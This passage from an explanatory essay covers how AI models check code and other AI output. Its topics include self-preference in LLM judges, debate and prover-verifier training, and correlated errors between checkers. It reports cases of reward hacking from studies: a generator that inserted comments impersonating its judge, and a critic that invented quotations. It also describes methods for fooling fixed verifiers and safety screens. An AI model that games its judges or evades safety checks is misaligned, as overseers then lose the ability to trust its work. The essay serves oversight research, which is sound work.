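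Curl's experience fits this version. AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes there in less than a year, and models now routinely comment on proposed changes. Stenberg finds that after human reviewers have run out of objections to a complicated change, the models often still raise one or two, which are usually worth acting on. The models can check code against the internet protocols that curl implements and against the code's own comments. Both are references outside the code itself, and the protocol specifications are public. Stenberg still considers human reviews much better overall, partly because people keep changes in line with the project's design.

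Curl's maintainers most often overrule the models on whether a bug is a vulnerability, a question for which a reference answer is harder to find. The answer depends on what the project promises its users, what an attacker can realistically control, and how strict the maintainers have decided to be that year. Part of AWS's benchmark tests a similar difficulty, using identical code that is exploitable in one network and safe in another because a firewall-like rule blocks the attack. Models did worse on these samples, flagging the code and ignoring the rule beside it. Codex Security lets users edit the threat model it judges findings against, so a project can at least record its own criteria there.

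### Judging its own output

In several of these pipelines, the judge and the generator are the same model or closely related models. Claude re-examines its own findings, and Aardvark scans patches written by Codex, another OpenAI system. This would matter even if the judge had all the relevant rules, because models can favour their own output.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether models favour their own answers by comparing models' verdicts on chatbot answers with people's. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and an early version of Claude gave itself one about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to establish a bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained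 models to get better at recognising their own summaries of news articles. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. A model judging security findings may therefore favour its own even when the author's name is removed.

Both studies measured preferences between pieces of prose, where a model might favour its own answer because the answer is better. A bug report is either true or false, so a fairer test for security would be whether a model accepts more of its own false reports than of equally convincing false reports from another model. In the Mythos scan of curl, the maintainers rejected four of the five findings the model had upheld, but the scan can't show whether the model favoured its own work, because nobody gave the same five findings to a different model.

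## Training a generator and a checker against each other

A checker's bias does the most lasting harm during training, because the generator learns to produce whatever the bias favours. One remedy is to train the checker too, rewarding it for finding flaws in the generator's work that would otherwise be missed.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The mruby flaw, which an attacker could reach through either strings or arrays, makes a small example. Suppose a generator has time to secure only one of these routes, and a checker has time to attack only one. An attack on the secured route always fails. An attack on the unsecured route works 80% of the time for strings and 40% for arrays. A working exploit earns the checker one point and costs the generator one, so the checker's average gain is:

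| | Checker attacks strings | Checker attacks arrays |
|---|---|---|
| Generator secures strings | 0 | 0.4 |
| Generator secures arrays | 0.8 | 0 |

If the generator always secures strings, the checker will learn to attack arrays. The generator will then switch to arrays, and the checker will go back to strings. This cycle stops only when each side chooses at random, with probabilities that the other can't exploit.

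If the checker attacks strings with probability q, the generator expects to lose 0.4(1 − q) by securing strings and 0.8q by securing arrays. These are equal when q = 1/3. If the generator secures strings with probability p, the checker expects to gain 0.8(1 − p) by attacking strings and 0.4p by attacking arrays. These are equal when p = 2/3. At these probabilities the game is in equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the checker finds an exploit about 27% of the time.

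Every patch in this game still has a hole. Training helps when the generator can discover a third move that closes both routes, such as correcting the limit in mruby's compiler. That move loses nothing whatever the checker does, so a generator facing an unpredictable checker has a reason to learn it. If the checker only ever attacked strings, the generator would lose nothing by securing only strings and would have no reason to learn a better move. This assumes that the two sides can't both gain by colluding.

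### Debate before a weaker judge

Running the exploit shows who won that game, but many questions have no such test. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game with a human judge for these questions. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge, who may know far less than either model, decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning.

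The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty should be the winning strategy. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the 2018 paper did not formally analyse the game.

Irving and colleagues proved their result for an idealised judge, which can do only quick calculations but never makes a mistake. Working alone, this judge can solve only problems that are quick to solve. If a model shows it an answer, it can also settle problems whose answers are quick to check, such as a Sudoku. If a second model replies to the first, the judge can also settle questions like "Is there a patch that no attack can get past?" One model proposes the patch, the other proposes its best attack, and the judge only has to check whether that attack works.

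Each further turn lets the judge settle a more complicated question. If the number of turns can grow moderately with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, not a forecast of what trained models will achieve.

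The judge can manage with so little work because a debate follows only one line of an argument. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. The debate could go like this:

1. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She says 95 below 500, which is correct, and 74 from 500 up, which is one too many.
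2. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half as the false one.
3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again points to the part with the false count.
4. After about ten splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 833 is prime. The judge divides 833 by 7 and finds that it is not.

The judge has refuted a claim about 1,000 numbers by checking some additions and one number. A claim about a billion numbers would take only about 30 splits.

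*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about code. A reviewing model claims that a function written by a coding model returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

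### Arguments too long to refute

Bob could always point to the false half because he could count the primes himself. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano identified the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when Bob can't locate the error. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong in a way that neither debater can find. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but if he picks a step at random, he has only one chance in 1,000 of picking the flawed one. The judge can't accept his word that there is an error, because he could say the same about a sound argument. A function-by-function argument that a large program has no vulnerabilities could have this form.

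One reply, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), guarantees that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the full argument can be too long even for the AI to produce.

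In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice still breaks her claim into steps, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a step and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If Bob can't tell which of the 1,000 steps is wrong, he can give each a probability of 99.9%. If Alice can't find the bad step either, she can't show that any of his estimates is unreasonable, so she loses. Bob can therefore win without finding the flaw, and he needs only somewhat more computation than Alice.

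The same can happen to a sound argument of 1,000 steps. If the steps are independent and each is 99.9% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. Even if Alice proves one step beyond doubt, she shows only that Bob's estimate for that step was off by 0.1 percentage points.

The method therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. In code review, this might mean supplying enough tests that no single one is decisive. Without a stable argument, the method rejects true claims as well as false ones, which causes false alarms but avoids false acceptances. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

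### How well judges follow a debate

The theory assumes that the judge is reliable once the question is small enough. Irving and colleagues tested this only on images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance.

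Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single model that argued for one answer did not help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

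People are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges wrote 196 explanations for debates in which one side used an argument aimed at a cognitive bias. In 121 of these (62%), the judge had sided with that debater.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests why model judges vary so much. The study paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic, a second model that assessed the proposed answer, cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its false alarm rate. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had the critic's assessment. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying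 on a critic, a team can measure whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge keeps checking for itself.

### Training a small verifier

The judge in a debate usually stays the same while the debaters learn. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the judge too. They had noticed that a model rewarded only for correct answers became very accurate on grade-school maths problems, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

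To get solutions that a weaker checker could follow, the researchers used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to score them. Both models returned to their starting state at the beginning of each round, which had three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the trained provers of all earlier rounds.
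2. The prover trains on a separate set of problems, with an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the examples for the next round.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had subtler flaws. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier one-hundredth their size within 8,000 training steps, but a verifier one-thousandth their size remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

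The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The later sneaky solutions also seemed harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

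Training was unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

The method also needs ground truth for every training problem, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. To train on patches, a team would need old bugs with known fixes or deliberately planted flaws.

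*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes splitting the helpful prover's work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. The solver can then be trained for correctness alone.

### Many tries against a fixed checker

If the checker does not learn, the generator can keep trying until it hits one of the checker's mistakes. Suppose a checker falsely accepts 2% of wrong patches, and a generator that can't find a correct patch keeps submitting wrong ones. If the tries are independent, the chance that the checker rejects all of the first 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. After 114 tries, that chance rises to 90%. To keep the risk over 50 tries down to 2%, the checker could accept only about one wrong patch in 2,500.

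This requires no intention to deceive. A program that asks a model to revise its patch until the judge accepts it is enough.

The danger of false acceptances is greatest on tasks that the generator can't do, because every patch the checker accepts is then wrong. If one patch in ten were correct, and the checker accepted every correct patch and about 2% of the wrong ones, about 85% of the accepted patches would be correct. Real tries are seldom independent, so fifty versions of nearly the same patch may have little more chance of getting a wrong patch accepted than one try. Training raises that chance, because it rewards the generator for each false acceptance.

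Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured the effect of repeated tries without any training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and kept the one that a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, choosing from more candidates raised the judge's scores but made the chosen solution less likely to be correct. On visual puzzles, doing so raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Extra tries can help when the judge's scores match correctness well enough.

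Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on maths problems, with a fixed judge's verdict as the reward. The following results are for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and three judges from the same family:

| Size of judge | Solutions accepted, before and after training | Solutions correct, before and after training |
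|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

A better judge limited the damage, but even the largest one accepted more solutions even though the generator hadn't improved. One solution it accepted was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Wang also trained two generators on the true answers. The larger one improved by 5.4 percentage points, which it had not done under any judge. The generator in the table showed no clear gain even then, so the judges don't fully explain its failure to improve. But its accuracy collapsed only under the weakest judge, not when it trained on the true answers.

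The same problem affects safety checks. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that a model given enough attempts could produce harmful training data that passed a safety screen.

### Training both sides

The Core War programs in *Digital Red Queen* became too specialised when they evolved against one fixed opponent, and language models can also become too specialised when trained this way. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared three ways of training an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get them past a model's safeguards, and the defender should refuse them.

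The defender quickly became almost perfectly harmless when it trained alone against fixed attacks, but it did poorly on tests with unfamiliar ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept succeeding, but often by changing what was being requested. When both learned together, the defender started out worse but ended up more robust. Tests with outside attacks matter because a fall in the attacker's success rate during joint training could also mean that the attacker had got worse, which is the ambiguity that ACEA addresses.

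An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), also reported that training debaters against each other raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic can stop the generator from learning to fool the judge. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, and a weaker, fixed model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate runs, the model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the vote and received the remaining share. If six votes favoured the solution, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

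Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy then stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

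The critic also had to be constrained, because in early runs it won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error.

In some runs, the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and errors. Letting the generator reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although its replies also came to rely on capital letters and accusations.

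It is less clear whether the critic needs training too. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic was enough to reverse the loss of accuracy on programming problems, and that selecting the critic's most effective arguments added almost nothing. These results may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment picked the best of 20 solutions, which puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run does. A fixed critic may work until the generator learns which errors the critic misses.

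A critic that detects an error may still have trouble convincing the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on the true answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately but improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Their main experiments also used one model as both generator and critic. Competition between the two roles won't expose an error that the model can't detect in either role.

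## Errors that the generator and the checker share

Using a different model as the checker helps only if it detects errors that the generator misses. If two models are each right 95% of the time but are wrong on the same cases, the second catches none of the first one's errors. The danger is false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim and nobody investigates it because neither model flagged it.

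### How often both are wrong

Suppose a generator and a checker both review the same 1,000 bad patches. The generator wrongly accepts 10% of them and the checker 5%. If their errors are unrelated, the checker also accepts 5% of the 100 patches that the generator accepted, so both accept five patches, or 0.5% of the total.

Errors are rarely unrelated. The correlation between them, written ρ, is 0 when they overlap only as often as chance predicts, and positive when they overlap more. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, chance predicts that both systems will be wrong in a share p₁p₂ of cases. The correlation is the excess over that share, divided by the standard deviation of each system's errors. For an error that occurs with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

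ρ = (false agreement − p₁p₂) / (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)))

Rearranging this gives

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues use this formula to split false agreement into the part due to the error rates alone and the part due to overlapping errors. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points, to the 0.5% expected by chance.

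| Correlation between errors | Bad patches that both accept | Checker's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5% because the checker accepts only 5% of the bad patches. The correlation can't reach 1 because the generator also makes errors that the checker avoids.

A good checker needs to be accurate as well as having errors that correlate weakly with the generator's. Suppose the team replaced this checker with one whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the generator's, but which accepts 15% of bad patches. False agreement would be 2.6%, slightly higher than with the more accurate checker at a correlation of 0.3.

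### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority output, as in von Neumann's circuits of unreliable components. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, the majority fails about three times in a million. A similar idea was in service by the mid-1980s on the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs controlled the flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

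Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million test cases.

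Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Several of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, the program has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so studying at different universities did not prevent these overlaps. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

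The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, called the students' programming process casual. He and his former students argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

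In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They add that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also cite a NASA experiment in which developers wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. A group that included John Kelly, one of their critics, analysed those programs as Knight and Leveson had analysed theirs, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson are a party to the dispute, but Kelly's involvement makes this replication more credible.

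Their conclusion was narrower than some critics suggested. They rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, but not the use of several programs. By their figures, the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40 on average. Voting therefore helped a good deal, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one test in a million.

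### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programmers who never meet can write programs that fail on the same inputs. Their model covers all the programs that competent people might write for one specification. An input's difficulty, d, is the share of these programs that fail on it. Two programs picked independently at random both fail on that input with probability d².

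The overall rate of joint failure is therefore the average of d² over all inputs. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average difficulty is simply p, the failure rate of a typical program, so

joint failure = p² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, programs will fail together more often than they would by chance, even if their authors never communicate.

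Suppose that a tenth of the inputs are hard and half of all programs fail on each of them, while no program ever fails on the rest:

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | One program fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Easy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 2.5% |

If the errors were independent, both systems would fail on 0.25% of inputs (5% of 5%), but they both fail on 2.5%. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of difficulty. By the earlier formula, the errors have a correlation of 0.47.

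This calculation treats both programs as coming from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for both. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes a later model by Littlewood and Miller that drops this assumption. If two development methods lead to trouble with different inputs, the resulting programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, if the second program came from a method that had trouble only with a different tenth of the inputs, the two would never fail together. The case for using a different AI model as the checker depends on the two models having trouble with different inputs.

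*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 69 attempts at the same specification used combinations of 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

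Taking the majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen to less than one. The count of 429 tests understates the overlap, because many programs failed on the same hard inputs. Given these averages, about 30% of all possible trios must have failed on a typical one of those tests.

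Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity behind the students' shared faults, possibly because the students could email questions, while the agents had only the document, some examples and a short prompt. If ambiguity is the cause, clarifying the specification would help more than adding another model. This fits Zietsman's finding that models often caught a bug once the code's comments stated the rule that the bug broke.

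### Whether a different developer's model helps

Researchers who use a model as a judge often choose one that didn't write the output, partly because models can favour their own work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, point out that this practice assumes models differ in ways that matter. They tested the assumption on more than 350 models, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions and ratings of job applications.

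Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to a set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Some of this excess is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But whatever the reason they agree, a judge that finds the same wrong option tempting will mark it as correct.

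Models from the same company shared more of their errors, but the effect was only about two percentage points on these questions after Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy. Models from different companies could also make similar errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for a shared developer.

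Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how such similarity affects a judge's verdicts. To measure similarity, they counted only agreement beyond what the two models' accuracy would produce by chance, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was.

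In the experiment, 39 models answered 8,707 questions both as multiple-choice questions and in their own words. Nine judge models, some of them among the 39, then marked the written answers without an answer key. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. After correction for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

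In one case, the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, the small Qwen model had been right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so a team that used this judge to choose between them would have picked the less accurate model.

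Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but neither study gives reason to expect that progress alone will make checkers more independent.

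### Why lower correlation may change little

Gorbett and colleagues measured how choosing a model from a different family, a group of related models, affects false agreement. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims, including number comparisons, common misconceptions and judgements about film reviews. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

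They used the probes to compare families:

| Probe type | Pairing | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Correlation fell with both types of probe, but false agreement fell by about a point with one and rose slightly with the other. This can happen because about half of the false agreement came from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which depends only on accuracy, so a modest fall in correlation affected only the other half. Some of the models available for pairing across families were also less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left out the two families with only one model each, correlation still fell, but false agreement fell by a point or not at all.

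False agreement varied far more than this across individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. The choice of partner can therefore matter a great deal, but the developer's name is a poor basis for choosing one. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

Accuracy had a clearer effect. When the researchers adjusted the models' answers to accept claims as often as the mass-mean probes did, two models' answers falsely agreed on 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for the probes. Almost all of the difference came from the probes' greater accuracy, as the probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated as those of the answers.

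The comparison of model families used probes, but a deployed checker gives written verdicts, and its family might matter more or less for those. The models also judged ready-made claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has generated.

The advice to choose a checker from another developer is therefore reasonable but weak. If two candidates are equally accurate, the one from another developer will probably share somewhat fewer errors with the generator. But a team that switches to a noticeably less accurate checker just because it comes from another developer may well end up with more false agreement.

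### A test that needs no ground truth

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, but a team that needs a checker usually doesn't know this. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution. They give each model two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and the team can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

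The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower limit on the rate of false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The test detects only these six shared errors, so it gives a lower limit of 6%, although the actual rate is 10%.

In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right. If the other claim in a pair were the true one, the models would still give the same answers, and agreement on the truth would become a shared error. Nobody can therefore tell from the answers alone whether two models are both right or share an error, and more pairs of the same kind would not help.

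For a patch, the two contradictory statements might be "every path that this patch accepts lies inside the target folder" and "this patch accepts some path outside the target folder". If the generator and the checker both accepted both statements, the contradiction would reveal their confusion. But if both believed that the 2016 plexus-utils patch was safe, they would accept the first statement and reject the second, and the test would find nothing wrong.

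After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but the test could certify only 2% to 11%. The test detects the least where the models are most consistent, so a result near zero may mean that they share few errors or that they share errors without contradicting themselves. Its guarantee also holds only if the two claims in each pair of claims cannot both be true.

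### Nine judges, about two votes

If one checker finds too few errors, a team might add several more checkers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

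A formula from survey statistics converts that correlation into a number of independent votes. Averaging n independent verdicts divides their variance by n. If the verdicts have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel is therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five such judges are worth 1.95 votes and a hundred would be worth 2.52. However many judges the team adds, the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6.

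The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. Weighting the judges by their accuracy made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. A team could still reduce errors by requiring unanimity, since the error rate for simple majorities was 28%, but this would leave more than two thirds of the items undecided.

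The result does not depend on disputed items, which are a weakness of this test because people often disagree about what a sentence implies. On items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes. On another task, where judges chose the better of two answers and the right choice was fixed in advance, they were worth 1.99. Kohli did not test code review and notes that correlations could be different there.

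In this panel too, judges from the same family had only slightly more strongly correlated errors than judges from different families, and none of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports a larger gap. Its 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt, had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Using the same formula, *SynthAVE* estimates that the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when most of its votes are redundant. But adding the same model with a new prompt helped less than adding a model from a new family.

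### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All these correlations and error rates are averages over a particular set of inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, both the failure rate and the variance depend on how often each input occurs, and in security an attacker can change those frequencies.

In the earlier example, a tenth of the inputs were hard, and two programs failed together on 2.5% of all inputs. An attacker who sends only hard inputs raises that rate to 25%. Measuring the correlation between the programs' failures on these inputs would not reveal the problem, because the hard inputs are all equally difficult. With no variance in difficulty, the programs fail independently and the correlation is zero.

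An attacker who finds one input that defeats both systems can reuse it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders may exploit a hole intensively until somebody fixes it. They still defend using probabilities in security, because a system's owner is uncertain about when an attacker will find a new hole. If the two systems rarely fail together on ordinary inputs, an attacker may take longer to find an input that defeats both, but that does not limit the damage once they find it.

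Knight and Leveson's results show how much more often a majority vote can fail when an attacker chooses the inputs. With random inputs, a majority vote among three programs failed about 40 times in a million on average. But an attacker who knew one of the two inputs that made eight of the 27 programs fail could use it to defeat about one in five of all possible trios every time.

Such inputs may be hard to find. In the contests that Jain, Hartmann and Li staged, text that had defeated one model seldom worked on another, so using different models protected against the reuse of old attacks. But each of those attackers targeted a single defender. If attackers can try inputs on both systems, they can search directly for one that defeats both. At the 2.5% false agreement rate in the first example, an attacker who submits 50 unrelated bad patches has about a 71% chance of getting at least one past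 both systems. If the two systems' errors were independent, the chance would be 22%.

Designers can sometimes build systems so that they cannot fail together. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run several variants of a program on the same input and watch for differences in behaviour. They build the variants so that an input that can exploit one cannot exploit another. For example, if two copies of a program occupy entirely different memory addresses, an exploit that relies on one exact address can work on at most one copy, even if the attacker knows everything about both.

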